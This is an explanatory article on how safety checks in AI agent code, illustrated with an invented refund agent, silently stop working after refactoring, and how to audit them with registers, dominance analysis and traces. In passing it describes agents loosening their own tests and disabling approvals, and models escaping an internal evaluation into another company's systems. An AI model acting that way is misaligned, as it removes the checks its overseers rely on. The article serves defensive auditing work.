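# Vestigial safeguards: how safety checks in AI product code stop working during refactoring, and how to find them

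## What a vestigial safeguard is and how code acquires one

A vestigial safeguard is a safety check that remains in a program's code but no longer affects what the program does in production, where it serves real users. "Safeguard" here covers any code or configuration meant to block, limit, approve or record a dangerous action or output. A safeguard's protected action is the act it is meant to control, such as paying out money, running a command or answering a dangerous question. Ordinary maintenance can make a safeguard lose its effect, as the following invented example shows.

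An online shop runs a customer-support agent, a language model that reads complaints, looks up orders and may issue refunds. The shop does not want a language model handing out large sums, or paying customers who look like fraudsters, so an engineer writes this:

```
def check_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 200:                                # dollars
        return BLOCK
    score = fraud_service.score(order.customer)     # 0 to 1
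    if score > 0.8:
        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW

def issue_refund(order, amount):
    if check_refund(order, amount) == ALLOW:
        payments.refund(order, amount)
```

The agent's refund tool calls `issue_refund`, and no other code touches the payment system. If the agent tries to refund $340, the check returns BLOCK and no money moves.

`check_refund` is part of the agent harness, the program around a language model that runs its tool calls, keeps its state and applies checks. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, two of which constrain what the agent does. The sandbox sets the technical boundary around the agent's code. `check_refund` is a rule in the other component, the permission model, which decides which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking.

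The shop could also write "never refund more than $200" into the model's instructions, and probably should. But Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as context visible to the model, not as an enforced rule, and they place mandatory checks outside the model's discretion. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires an agent harness, by definition, to have at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The layer around the model can have a large effect. Gertler and colleagues cite an OpenAI result in which the measured propensity of its models to compromise systems outside a test's scope could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. That figure comes from a single evaluation, and an unknown part of the reduction is due to the system prompt.

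### Three changes that leave the check in place

Each of the following changes starts again from the working code above.

**Dead caller.** The shop gives its agent more tools, and the team replaces the hand-written handlers with one general executor that looks up a tool by name and runs it.

```
TOOLS = {"refund": payments.refund, "find_order": orders.find}

def execute(call):
    return TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)
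```

The table's "refund" entry points to the payment client instead of `issue_refund`, so nothing in production calls `issue_refund` any more. That makes it a dead caller, meaning code that calls a safeguard but never runs in production. A search for `check_refund` still finds a definition and a call, and the unit tests still pass because they call the function directly.

Programmers call this dead code. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) lists unused code, unreachable code and lava flow as other names for it. Treating these names as synonyms hides a distinction that matters for safeguards. *DCE-LLM* (2025), a paper on removing dead code with language models, defines unreachable code as code that can never execute, and unused code as code that may execute but whose result no other computation uses.

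The executor is also a small case of architecture erosion, the growing gap between a system's intended and actual structure. *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* (2021) traces the concept to a 1992 paper by Perry and Wolf. The shop's intended structure had one path to the payment system, with a check on it, and the executor added a second path. The engineer filling in the tool table was in roughly the position a practitioner described in *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), where the original blueprint gets lost and "you can't know architecture structure and boundaries anymore".

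**Removed dependency.** The fraud-score service sometimes times out, and every time-out crashes a refund and produces an angry customer. An engineer wraps the call:

```
    try:
        score = fraud_service.score(order.customer)
    except ServiceError:
        score = 0
```

This is arguably reasonable for a service that is down ten minutes a month. A year later, another team retires the service. Now every call raises the error, every customer scores zero, and the fraud check never blocks anyone. The service has become a removed dependency, something a safeguard needs that no longer exists. The fault is hard to spot because the $200 limit in the same function still works, so `check_refund` continues to block refunds.

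A safeguard fails open if the action proceeds when the safeguard cannot run, and fails closed if the action is blocked. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state when more secure ones are available. According to the entry, the motive is usually to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs low, which is what the engineer was trying to do. If the handler had returned BLOCK instead, refunds would have been unavailable for ten minutes a month, but the retirement would have stopped every refund in the shop and someone would have noticed within hours.

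**Unset default.** The finance team wants to change the limit without waiting for a software release, so an engineer moves it to an environment variable, a named value that the server supplies when the program starts.

```
    limit = os.environ.get("REFUND_LIMIT")
    if limit and amount > float(limit):
        return BLOCK
```

The engineer sets the variable on the test server, where everything works, but nobody sets it in production. There the lookup returns nothing, so the first part of the condition is false and the program never checks the amount. An unset default is a setting that nobody supplies and whose fallback leaves a safeguard off. It is one form of misconfiguration, a fault in a program's settings rather than its logic. A feature flag, a switch that turns a code path on or off without a new release, can cause the same problem if the path contains a check and the flag is off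 by default.

The limit depends on the effective configuration, which is the set of values a running process uses after combining all files, flags and defaults, so reading the code is not enough to determine it. Gertler and colleagues want operators to record this configuration at the start of every run, partly because a description written at release becomes outdated when somebody changes a tool list or a permission policy separately.

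The engineers who wrote the executor and moved the limit would both have called the work refactoring. Martin Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines that as a change to software's internal structure "without changing its observable behavior". Blocking a $340 refund is observable behaviour, but only to somebody who attempts a $340 refund. A test suite full of $30 and $80 refunds gives the same results before and after. Read strictly, Fowler's definition excludes both changes. He uses a more general word, "restructuring", for reorganising code by other means. Working programmers use "refactoring" more loosely, for restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged. The loose sense is the useful one for safeguards, because they get lost when restructuring changes behaviour it was meant to preserve.

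The changes can also accumulate. With the fraud service retired and the variable missing, `check_refund` runs on every refund and cannot return BLOCK. Gertler and colleagues describe a similar accumulation, which they call progressive envelope degradation, in agents that edit their own harness. In their scenario, the agent loosens a test, then gives a new tool write access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. No single step necessarily shows the full loss of control. The effect would be the same if three engineers made these edits in three different quarters.

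### Four conditions for a live safeguard

A safeguard is live when all of these hold:

1. Every production path to the protected action passes through it. The new executor broke this one.
2. Everything it depends on exists. The retired fraud service broke this one.
3. Its configuration makes it enforce. The missing variable broke this one.
4. Its verdict changes what happens.

None of the changes above touched the last condition, but it is easy to break. Someone rewrites `issue_refund` so that it calls `check_refund`, writes the answer to a log and then pays regardless, perhaps as a trial run before enforcement that never comes. The check runs, consults a working fraud service, applies the right limit and reaches the right verdict, and the money goes out anyway. (For a safeguard whose whole job is to record, the equivalent fault is a record that never arrives anywhere.)

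A safeguard is vestigial when its code remains but any of the four conditions fails. One function can contain several safeguards. `check_refund` contains two, a limit and a fraud check, and either can fail while the other works. A safeguard can also be live on one path and vestigial on another, because production execution can begin at several entry points, such as an API route, a command or a scheduled job. For example, a check may cover refunds made in the chat window but not those made in a nightly batch. One control also cannot substitute for another. Gertler and colleagues point out that sandboxing and permissions fail independently, since a perfectly isolated process can still do something unauthorised inside its own workspace. A safeguard can be vestigial even if it never worked. A check that shipped with its setting missing fails the third condition, as does one that lost its setting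 later.

A vestigial safeguard is therefore not always dead code. The dead caller is unreachable code, as *DCE-LLM* uses the term, and the ignored verdict is close to unused code. The other two faults fit neither category, because the fraud check runs and the program uses its result, and the limit would work if somebody set the variable.

Software safety standards also define "dead code" differently, as *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) shows. DO-178C, the aviation standard, limits the term to code that a development error left behind and that cannot execute in any operational configuration, so the refund limit would not count. MISRA C:2012, a set of coding rules for C, defines it as "operations that can be removed without affecting program behaviour". This definition fits a vestigial safeguard much more closely, because deleting one does not change how production behaves, at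 least until somebody changes the configuration.

### Weak, missing, obsolete and switched off

A weak safeguard still runs and affects the outcome, but it misses cases. If `check_refund` compared amounts without converting currencies, a refund of 190 pounds would wrongly pass a limit of 200 dollars. A better check would fix that bug because the safeguard is still live. But improving the fraud model does nothing for refunds if the refund path no longer calls it.

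A missing safeguard is one that nobody wrote, such as a limit on how much store credit the agent can grant. An auditor can find it by listing the dangerous actions and looking for those with no check beside them. This method misses a vestigial safeguard, because the list shows a refund check beside "refunds" and the auditor moves on.

An obsolete safeguard still works, but the danger it guarded against is gone. Suppose the payment provider now rejects any refund above $50. The shop's own $200 limit would still block a $340 refund, but the provider would reject that refund anyway, so deleting the limit is just cleanup. Deleting a vestigial check because someone thinks it is obsolete removes the last sign that the action ever needed a check. Tools that find dead code can't detect this mistake, because whether the danger remains depends on the shop's business rather than its code.

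Some safeguards are turned off deliberately. The AI company Anthropic has outside organisations test its models before release with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it has asked all of them to commit to a set of best practices. It also describes new controls to stop Anthropic's own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations. The same company therefore has to permit reduced safeguards in one place and prevent them in another. Car safety engineers make a similar distinction. According to *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, their industry's standard, ISO 26262, names "deactivated code" separately from dead code. In a source file, a safeguard turned off deliberately can look identical to one turned off by accident. To tell them apart, an auditor needs a record of who made the decision, for which traffic,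 and until when. Without that record, the auditor has little choice but to treat the safeguard as vestigial.

### Why nobody notices

When a product feature breaks, users complain. If the agent stopped issuing refunds, the shop would hear about it within the hour. But when the refund check breaks, the customer who receives $340 has no reason to write in. The engineer who watches the count of blocked refunds sees it drop to zero, as it also does on a day when nobody asks for a large refund.

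How much the shop should worry about a period with no blocked refunds depends on how often the working check blocks one. Assume that the refunds it should block come in independently and at a steady rate. If there are normally ten a day, the chance of a day with none is e<sup>−10</sup>, about one in 22,000, so somebody should investigate. If there is normally one a month, the chance of a week with none is e<sup>−7/30</sup>, or 79 percent, and the chance of going without one falls to 5 percent only after three months. Checks against the most serious actions, such as wiping a production database, may go years without blocking anything, so a lack of blocks is almost no evidence that they have stopped working.

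The line in the model's instructions makes the broken check harder to notice. As long as the model mostly follows "never refund more than $200", large refunds stay rare, and the function meant to enforce the limit can be useless for months before it matters.

Routine maintenance can also make a dead check look as if it still runs. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* describes a case study of an industrial web application in which 48 percent of the modifications to dead methods were unnecessary, for instance because developers later removed the method. A recent commit to a safeguard is therefore not evidence that it still works. MITRE observes that failing open gives administrators, at the least, a "false sense of security", and the other kinds of decay do the same.

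The time between a safeguard's failure and its discovery is its latent period. Aircraft engineers have long worried about such faults, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, has a section on "Significant Latent Failures". In AI products the period can be long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flag meant for internal use kept the bioweapon classifiers and their logging off for eleven months. Nobody appears to have published a rate for such cases in AI products, so we don't know how common they are. MITRE noted in 2008 that companies rarely publicly report fail-open design faults, because such faults are hard to fix.

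## Listing the safeguards and the actions each must cover

An audit for vestigial safeguards needs a list of the safeguards and the actions each must cover. Searching the code for words like "guard", "check", "validate" and "policy" is the quickest way to make one, but it finds only routes that have a guard or look as if they do. In the shop's code, this search finds `check_refund`, and then `issue_refund`, which calls it. It misses the new executor, which sends refunds straight to the payment client, because nothing in the executor has a name that suggests safety.

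The inventory should therefore start from the protected actions and work backwards. For refunds:

1. Name the action by its effect, such as "money goes to a customer".
2. Find every function in the shop's own code that produces this effect. Here there is one, `payments.refund`.
3. Trace back from that function to every entry point that can reach it. Call-graph analysis, which maps which functions can call which others, does part of this work.
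4. Beside each route, write down the safeguards that stand on it.

A route with nothing beside it either never had a check or has lost one, and the code's history usually shows which.

Step 1 names actions by their effect because an interface can change while the effect stays the same. "The refund tool" names an interface, and the engineer who wrote the executor replaced that interface but left the effect in place. Naming the effect also helps auditors find actions nobody has guarded yet. An auditor who asks how the agent can give a customer something of value will probably think of store credit, which had no limit. If the categories are too broad, no single rule fits them, so how broad to make them is a judgement call.

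An auditor can draft the list of actions from the credentials that the agent's process holds, since a program can't pay out money without a payment key or wipe a database without access to it. A model needs no credential to answer a dangerous question, however, so the auditor also has to list the places where model output reaches a user.

Searching the code for checks is still worthwhile after listing the routes, because a check that is on none of them may be vestigial.

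### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Security engineers call the goal complete mediation, which means that a system checks every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in the design principles they published in 1975. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that some of these principles had become staples of security practice, but that complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

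The mechanism for achieving it is slightly older. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel favoured a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

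One of Anderson's examples failed the second requirement. On the HIS 635, a mainframe of the time, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement suspended. If the supervisor itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software were 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too long for anyone to analyse completely. The shop's refund check, at seven lines, easily meets the size requirement, but it fails because the executor never runs it.

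Anderson also held that if the monitor has to be suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to test. So if the shop lets an overnight job pay refunds without the check, it should list that job among its safeguards and examine it as carefully as it examines the check.

Anderson argued that when designers add controls piecemeal, nobody can determine whether every part that needs a control has one, or even where controls are needed. The same problem applies to most product code today. An inventory organised by action is a modest way to make this possible to check.

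*CONTINUITY* (2026), a paper on agents, includes the same requirement. Its scheme allows a protected action only with a valid permit, and anyone deploying it must list the protected classes of effect and route every interface that can produce them through a broker. The paper's test software deliberately includes a second path that bypasses the broker. The effect still occurs on that path even though the permit system on the normal path works correctly, which is the same fault as in the executor.

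Product teams can't assume that their framework does this for them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of three agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. None had a deterministic, fail-closed check on the concrete values in a tool call, such as an amount of money, before the action took effect. The toolkits left complete mediation to whoever built the product. The audit covered public source code at fixed versions and tested no live service, so it shows which checks the toolkits leave to product teams but doesn't prove that any product is vulnerable. If a shop builds on such a toolkit, its own seven lines may be the only check on the amount.

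### What 157 open-source agents contain

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at how existing agent projects handle this. They started from public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars as of May 2026, found through curated lists, links from related projects and searches such as "AI agent" and "coding agent". A rerun of the searches returned 5,852 results, including duplicates. To qualify, a project had to use a language model, contain an executable entry point or package manifest, and give the model a way to act, such as calling tools, running commands or editing files. Of the 157 projects that qualified, nearly half help write software; 42 automate software engineering and 30 are coding assistants.

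Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and sorted what they found into four layers:

- **Execution surfaces**, where the agent can receive requests or affect other systems.
- **Safeguards**, which constrain, validate or monitor what the model does.
- **Testing artefacts**, including benchmarks and evaluation scripts as well as ordinary tests.
- **Risk scenarios**, in which untrusted text or the agent's own behaviour might reach something sensitive.

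The reviewers had to base every label on something visible in the repository. They also recorded capabilities separately from controls, listing command-line access as a capability and the approval prompt in front of it as a control. A safeguard inventory needs the same separation, because otherwise it would not show which capabilities have no control.

| What the reviewers recorded | Projects | Share of 157 |
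|---|---|---|
| Several routes to similar authority | 152 | 96.8% |
| An action checked in interactive use that another mode can also reach | 123 | 78.3% |
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The first row matters most for an inventory. When a project has several routes to similar authority, a control on one route may not cover the others. Of those 152 projects, 142 had an approval or authorisation control somewhere, 106 had some form of sandboxing and 101 had permission rules. The typical project therefore has safeguards and more than one way to act, so a list of its safeguards would look reassuring even if some routes had no control. Dai and colleagues say the controls are applied unevenly across routes, but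 they don't count how many of the 142 projects had a control on every route, which is the number an auditor would most want.

The last row is for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them. Of the projects that the reviewers thought needed tests for this, 97.8 percent had none.

These figures count visible mechanisms, which Dai and colleagues stress may not work. Even after the changes involving the executor, the retired fraud service and the missing variable, the invented shop's repository would still get labels for an authorisation control and safety tests, because `check_refund` and its unit tests are all there. The figures can also miss controls that a hosting company or model provider applies from outside, since a repository doesn't show them. The researchers used language models to help find candidate evidence, checked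 the candidates by hand, and did not measure how often reviewers agreed. Closed-source products may also differ from popular open-source ones. For these reasons, nobody can calculate a rate of vestigial safeguards from the study, but it is good evidence that the conditions for them are nearly universal.

It first recommends defining controls by the protected action or asset instead of by interface, so that the same boundary applies however a request arrives.

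### Checking a control's records against the kernel's

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured which actions a deployed control checks. It compared the control's own records with events in the operating system's kernel, the core layer that programs go through to open files, start other programs or use the network.

A script replays 15 fixed actions through an agent harness with no model running, so that every run is the same. Measurement begins only after the control has refused an action it must deny. The control writes a record of each decision it makes, while a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. Afterwards guardscope matches the two sets of records and sorts each action:

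- An action is "checked" if it reached the control and the control made a decision about it.
- It is "bypassed" if it took effect without any decision.
- It is "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

When the control recorded a refusal, guardscope also checks that the kernel record contains no trace of the action. This would catch a safeguard that returns the right verdict but doesn't stop the action.

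Controls inside the harness checked 7 of the 15 actions, all of them tool calls. A control in the kernel checked seven others, none of them tool calls. Between them, the two placements covered 14 of the 15 actions, although no run combined them. Adding a gateway in front of a harness that already had its own check gave the controls more detail to inspect but covered no more actions.

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and derive that a control in the kernel could check 13 of them, including tool calls. The product they tested missed every tool call because it covered only the kernel operations its makers had connected it to. A register based on where the control sits would have wrongly listed tool calls as covered.

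The 15 test actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other eleven come from reasoning about the designs. Toyoda and colleagues use "checked" to mean only that the action passed through the control, whether or not the control decided correctly. A refund that passes through `check_refund` would count as checked even if the fraud service no longer existed. So guardscope tests whether production actions pass through a safeguard and whether a refusal holds, but it can't show that a safeguard's dependencies exist or that its settings are right.

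Monitors that cover more actions also tend to record less about each one. *Kairos* (2026) puts a reference monitor on the host machine, across the only channels out of the agent's environment, on the grounds that monitors at the tool-dispatch layer detect only the actions an agent declares. But a monitor so far from the application may have to infer an action's purpose. The kernel records in guardscope don't include message contents, so they could show a connection to a payment company but not whether the refund was for $30 or $340.

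For refunds, the payment provider's statement is a better independent record. Suppose `check_refund` logged every decision, including each ALLOW, and somebody compared the log with the statement daily. The first $30 refund to go through the executor would appear on the statement with no matching decision in the log. The shop would learn about the dead caller within a day, without waiting months for the agent to attempt a refund large enough to block. The same approach should work wherever an outside party keeps its own record of the action, as banks, email providers and cloud hosts generally do.

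### The safeguard register

A safeguard register records the results of the inventory. Each entry needs seven fields: the protected action, the entry points that can reach it, the safeguard's dependencies, settings, behaviour on failure and owner, and the last proof that the safeguard worked. The refund limit and the fraud check need separate entries.

Suppose an auditor fills in the register after all three changes, and after another team has added an overnight job that refunds cancelled orders by calling `payments.refund` directly.

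| Field | Refund limit | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|
| Protected action | Money goes to a customer | Money goes to a customer |
| Entry points | Chat agent: no check on the route. Overnight job: no check on the route, reason unknown | Same as for the limit |
| Dependencies | None outside the function | Fraud-score service, now retired |
| Settings | `REFUND_LIMIT`: 200 on the test server, missing in production | None; the 0.8 threshold is in the code |
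| Behaviour on failure | Allows the refund if the limit is missing | Allows the refund if the service does not answer |
| Owner | Finance team | Nobody; the last owner ran the retired service |
| Last proof that it worked | BLOCK on a $340 test refund, before the limit moved to a variable | None |

Each of the three faults is now visible in a particular cell. To find them, the auditor only had to fill in every cell from evidence instead of from memory.

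The code doesn't show whether the overnight job skips the limit on purpose. There may be a good reason for it to do so, since customers who cancel a $900 order should get $900 back. If so, the cell should record who agreed to the exemption and when, and the job should get an entry, as Anderson's rule about exceptions requires.

Internal and test environments also belong in the entry-point field. OpenAI reported in August 2026 on an incident in which its models broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Its production guardrails were not in force in those runs, and OpenAI wrote that they would have flagged the behaviour.

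The "Behaviour on failure" field needs two values, the intended behaviour and the behaviour in the code. The engineer who wrote `score = 0` meant it for short outages, and nobody decided that it should also apply when the service was retired. If the field contains only "allows", a later reader can't tell whether this is a policy or an accident.

The last field goes out of date fastest. The blocked $340 refund shows only that the safeguard worked with that day's code and settings, and the limit has since moved to an environment variable. The entry should therefore include the software version and configuration as well as the date. Each guardscope run records the exact versions of the harness, control, test actions and sensor so that somebody else can repeat it.

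### Keeping the register by hand or generating it

A team can write a first register by hand in a few days, and for a small product this is the right way to start. But the register will stay accurate only if people remember to update it even when they have forgotten the safeguard. The engineer who retires the fraud service probably doesn't know that the refund check depends on it, so has no reason to update the entry. An outdated register is arguably worse than none, since an auditor may accept "fraud-score service" in the dependency field without checking whether the service still exists.

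Alternatively, a program can generate the register from the code and the running system whenever the software changes. It can list the callers of `payments.refund` and the services and settings that `check_refund` uses. It can take the setting values from the effective configuration and the last proof from test results.

The static half of guardscope is a useful model for a safeguard register. It analyses a control's source code and judges each action path checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, citing the file that supports each verdict. The "uncertain" option is valuable because a generator that must answer yes or no will sometimes guess. When guardscope runs a measurement without the kernel sensor, it labels the results self-reported and unverified. The register could likewise use separate labels for what a program inferred from code and what a test confirmed. The kernel control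 that missed every tool call shows why the two need separate labels.

Generating the register also has a serious weakness, because it records only the present. Before the executor was added, a generated register would have listed a refund route with two safeguards, and the next day it would have listed one with none. Both would be accurate, and neither would show that anything had gone wrong. A program can't work out from the code that refunds are dangerous, that they ought to have a limit, or that the finance team should set it.

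So people should write down which safeguards each action requires, and a program should check which ones the code actually applies. The handwritten file can be short. For refunds, it needs only the protected action, the two safeguards that must cover it, any agreed exemptions, the intended behaviour on failure and an owner. It should be kept in the same repository as the code so that changes to either go through the same review. At each build, the program generates everything else and stops the release if the results don't match the file. If the program could follow a tool table that looks up functions by name, the executor would have failed its first build, with a message that a route to `payments.refund` lacked its required checks.

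The register can also become a vestigial safeguard if somebody turns off the comparison because it blocks an urgent release. The comparison should therefore have its own entry in the register, with an owner and the most recent proof that it stopped a bad build.

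## Finding safeguards that nothing in production calls

To fill in the register's entry-point field, an auditor needs to know whether any entry point can reach the refund check and whether every path to the payment goes through it. An ordinary dead-code tool can establish only the first. The second matters more, because a check can have callers in production while most refunds bypass it.

### Reachability and dominance in the refund agent

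When the shop's team wrote the new executor, it replaced the old handlers everywhere at once, and `check_refund` lost its last production caller. Suppose the team had been more cautious. It moves the chat window to the new executor and leaves refunds requested by email on the old one, which gives this call graph:

```
chat_api      ->  new_execute   ->  payments.refund
email_worker  ->  old_execute   ->  issue_refund
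issue_refund  ->  check_refund
issue_refund  ->  payments.refund
test_refund   ->  check_refund
```

A dead-code tool starts at the entry points, follows the function calls and lists every function it never reaches. From `email_worker` it reaches `issue_refund` and then `check_refund`, so it does not list `check_refund`. That result is correct, because the shop still blocks a $340 refund requested by email, but it misses that a customer who requests the same refund in the chat window gets it.

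The shop has lost a property called dominance. Node A of a graph dominates node B if every path from the start to B passes through A.

There is a complication. `check_refund` doesn't dominate `payments.refund` even in the original, correct code, because it returns its verdict to `issue_refund`, which then makes the payment. In a call graph the check sits to one side of the path. So the auditor has to split the work:

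- Inside `issue_refund`, does every path to the payment first run the check and get ALLOW? This depends on the order of the statements, and here anyone can confirm it by reading two lines.
- In the call graph, does `issue_refund` dominate `payments.refund`?

A function that passes the test on its own statements can serve as a gate for the action. To find out whether the gate dominates, add an artificial root with an arrow to every entry point. A node's dominators are then the node itself plus whatever dominators all its callers share:

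Dom(n) = {n} ∪ ⋂ Dom(p), taken over every caller p of n

Before the migration, both channels call `old_execute`, and the sets are:

- Dom(`old_execute`) = {root, `old_execute`}
- Dom(`issue_refund`) = {root, `old_execute`, `issue_refund`}
- Dom(`payments.refund`) = {root, `old_execute`, `issue_refund`, `payments.refund`}

The last set contains `issue_refund`, so no refund can avoid it. After the chat window moves, `payments.refund` has two callers:

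- Dom(`new_execute`) = {root, `chat_api`, `new_execute`}
- Dom(`issue_refund`) = {root, `email_worker`, `old_execute`, `issue_refund`}

These two sets share only the root, so Dom(`payments.refund`) shrinks to {root, `payments.refund`} and the gate has gone. (If functions call each other in loops, the program repeats the calculation until the sets stop changing.)

An easier way to get the same answer is to delete `issue_refund` from the graph and search again for a path from any entry point to `payments.refund`. Any remaining path is a bypass, and the build can print it in the error message (here, `chat_api` → `new_execute` → `payments.refund`).

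The deletion method also works when an action has several gates. If the team writes a separate check into the new executor, each gate covers only one channel, so neither dominates the payment. But deleting both leaves no path to the payment, which is the result the shop wants. Before it searches, the program should therefore delete every gate listed in the register as approved for the action, and every entry point with an agreed exemption.

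| State of the migration | Can production reach `check_refund`? | Does `issue_refund` dominate the payment? | Dead-code tool reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Chat moved, email not | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Both moved | No | No | `check_refund` is dead, if the tool ignores tests |

### The procedure

1. List the entry points from what the shop deploys, such as the web server's routes, the scheduler's jobs and the queues that worker programs read. The source code may not mention a job that somebody defined in the scheduler.

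2. Build the call graph from the code that production is running. This can differ from the latest source. Eder, Junker and colleagues (2012), in *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, analysed the compiled files of an insurance system because several teams released its components on different schedules, which made it hard to determine the full source of any version in use. If two servers can run different versions, each version needs its own graph.

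3. Remove callers that exist only in tests. Otherwise `test_refund` would make `check_refund` look live after both channels had moved. Deciding what counts as a test can take some work. Eder and colleagues went through 24 methods with one of the system's developers to improve their filters, which removed unit tests and batch jobs that never ran in production.

4. For each protected action, delete the approved gates and exempt entry points and search for a remaining path.

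5. Confirm the result with production traces. Each time `payments.refund` runs, record the chain of calls that led to it. Any chain without `issue_refund` is a bypass.

The trace in step 5 should be on the payment rather than the check, so that small refunds also reveal the bypass. If a queue separates the agent from the payment code, the chain of calls stops at the queue, so the shop needs an identifier that stays with each refund through the queue.

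Many developers do much less than this. Romano, Vendome and colleagues interviewed six software professionals for *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code* (2020), who said they didn't plan work specifically to find dead code and mostly used ordinary editor features. One described right-clicking on a method and choosing "Find Usages". In the half-migrated shop, that command would list `issue_refund` as a caller of `check_refund`, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the check was still in use.

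### Earlier attempts to find missing checks

In 2002 Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger examined the dominance question in a much larger program, the Linux kernel. Kernel developers were then adding authorisation hooks, points at which the kernel consults an access-control policy before it does something sensitive. The researchers used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check whether the hooks covered every sensitive operation.

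They labelled data instead of tracing paths. An object such as an open file began as "unchecked" and became "checked" when it passed through a hook, and functions that performed sensitive operations required checked objects. The tool reported each place where an unchecked object could reach one of these functions. It found several potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers demonstrated that one was real. In that case, the kernel authorised an operation on a file but looked the file up again before acting, so it could act on a different file.

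Checking dominance alone would miss this fault, because the hook did run on the path. The refund agent could have the same problem if `issue_refund` checked a $190 refund and then added shipping before paying it. So auditors reading the statements inside a gate should confirm that it pays the amount it checked.

The Linux method needs somebody to say which operations are sensitive. Monperrus and Mezini (2013), in *Detecting Missing Method Calls As Violations of the Majority Rule*, tried to infer missing calls from the code itself. For each place that uses an object, their tool counts similar places in the code. E is the number that make exactly the same calls, including the place being checked, and A is the number that make the same calls plus one more. The score is 1 − E/(E + A). If only one place omits a call that 99 similar places make, it scores 0.99 and is worth checking.

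Missing calls do get into finished code. Monperrus and Mezini searched the bug database of Eclipse, a programming tool, for phrases such as "does not call". They read the 211 matching reports and confirmed that 117 concerned a missing call. Most of the 117 were not about safeguards, so they show only that missing calls in general are common enough for people to report.

Majority voting would not help much with refunds, because the half-migrated shop has one path with the check and one without, which gives a score of 0.5 at best. If the shop later added three more unguarded paths, the guarded one would be the outlier. The method works better for checks that dozens of similar functions should make, such as a permission check at the start of every API route. For rare and serious actions, the rule has to be written in the register.

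### Where call graphs and traces go wrong

No program can build a perfect call graph. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* explains why, starting from the classic proof that no function can always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. If such a function existed, somebody could write a program that applies the function to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong. The same limit applies to reachability. If a call to `payments.refund` comes at the end of a program, deciding whether the program can reach the call means deciding whether it can finish.

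Every tool therefore approximates, and needs to report "uncertain" for cases it can't decide. According to *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, tools that miss real faults are unsuitable for safety-related work.

Agent code produces many uncertain verdicts, because agent programmers like to connect functions at run time. Three common patterns hide calls:

```
@tool("refund")                    # decorator
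def refund_tool(order, amount): ...

for plugin in installed_plugins(): # plug-in registry
    plugin.load()

TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)      # tool chosen by name
```

The decorator adds `refund_tool` to a list of tools when the program starts, and no line of the shop's code calls it by name. The registry loads whatever packages are on the server. In the last line, the model's output determines which function runs.

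A missing arrow has opposite effects on the two results. In the reachability search, it makes a live check look dead. Someone may lose an hour finding the caller, which is tolerable as long as they don't delete the check first. In the dominance search, it can hide the bypass. If the tool can't follow the lookup in `new_execute`, it draws no arrow from there to `payments.refund`. Then `issue_refund` appears to be the only caller of `payments.refund`, and the program reports that the gate covers every refund. So for dominance, an unresolved call should get an arrow to every function it might plausibly run, such as everything in the tool table. This will cause some false alarms, but without the extra arrows the search can miss the path that lost its check.

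Extra arrows can make the reachability search miss unused safeguards. Romano and colleagues describe an example in LaTeXDraw, a drawing program. When a user resizes a group of shapes, the program calls a rescaling method on each shape, so a call graph has an arrow to the rescaling method for dots. But the program never lets a group contain a dot, so that method never runs. A static tool would classify a safeguard as live even if all its callers were like this.

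Static tools also disagree with one another. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* cites a comparison of five static tools, which differed in how many calls they detected and how accurately. The paper's own tool, Lacuna, runs several static and dynamic analysers and merges their call graphs. It labels each call in the merged graph with the technique that found it, and treats any function that can't be reached from the program's root as dead. The safeguard register could use these labels to mark results as inferred or confirmed. *Dead Code Detection On Class Level* (Streitel, Steidl and Jürgens, 2014) also combines static and run-time information, and reports high precision in finding unused classes in three real systems.

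Run-time traces miss paths that nobody used while the trace was on. By the same calculation as for blocked refunds, a trace must run for about three years to have a 95 percent chance of catching a path that runs once a year on average. The shop can avoid the wait by sending a known-bad probe, a harmless input that a working safeguard must block.

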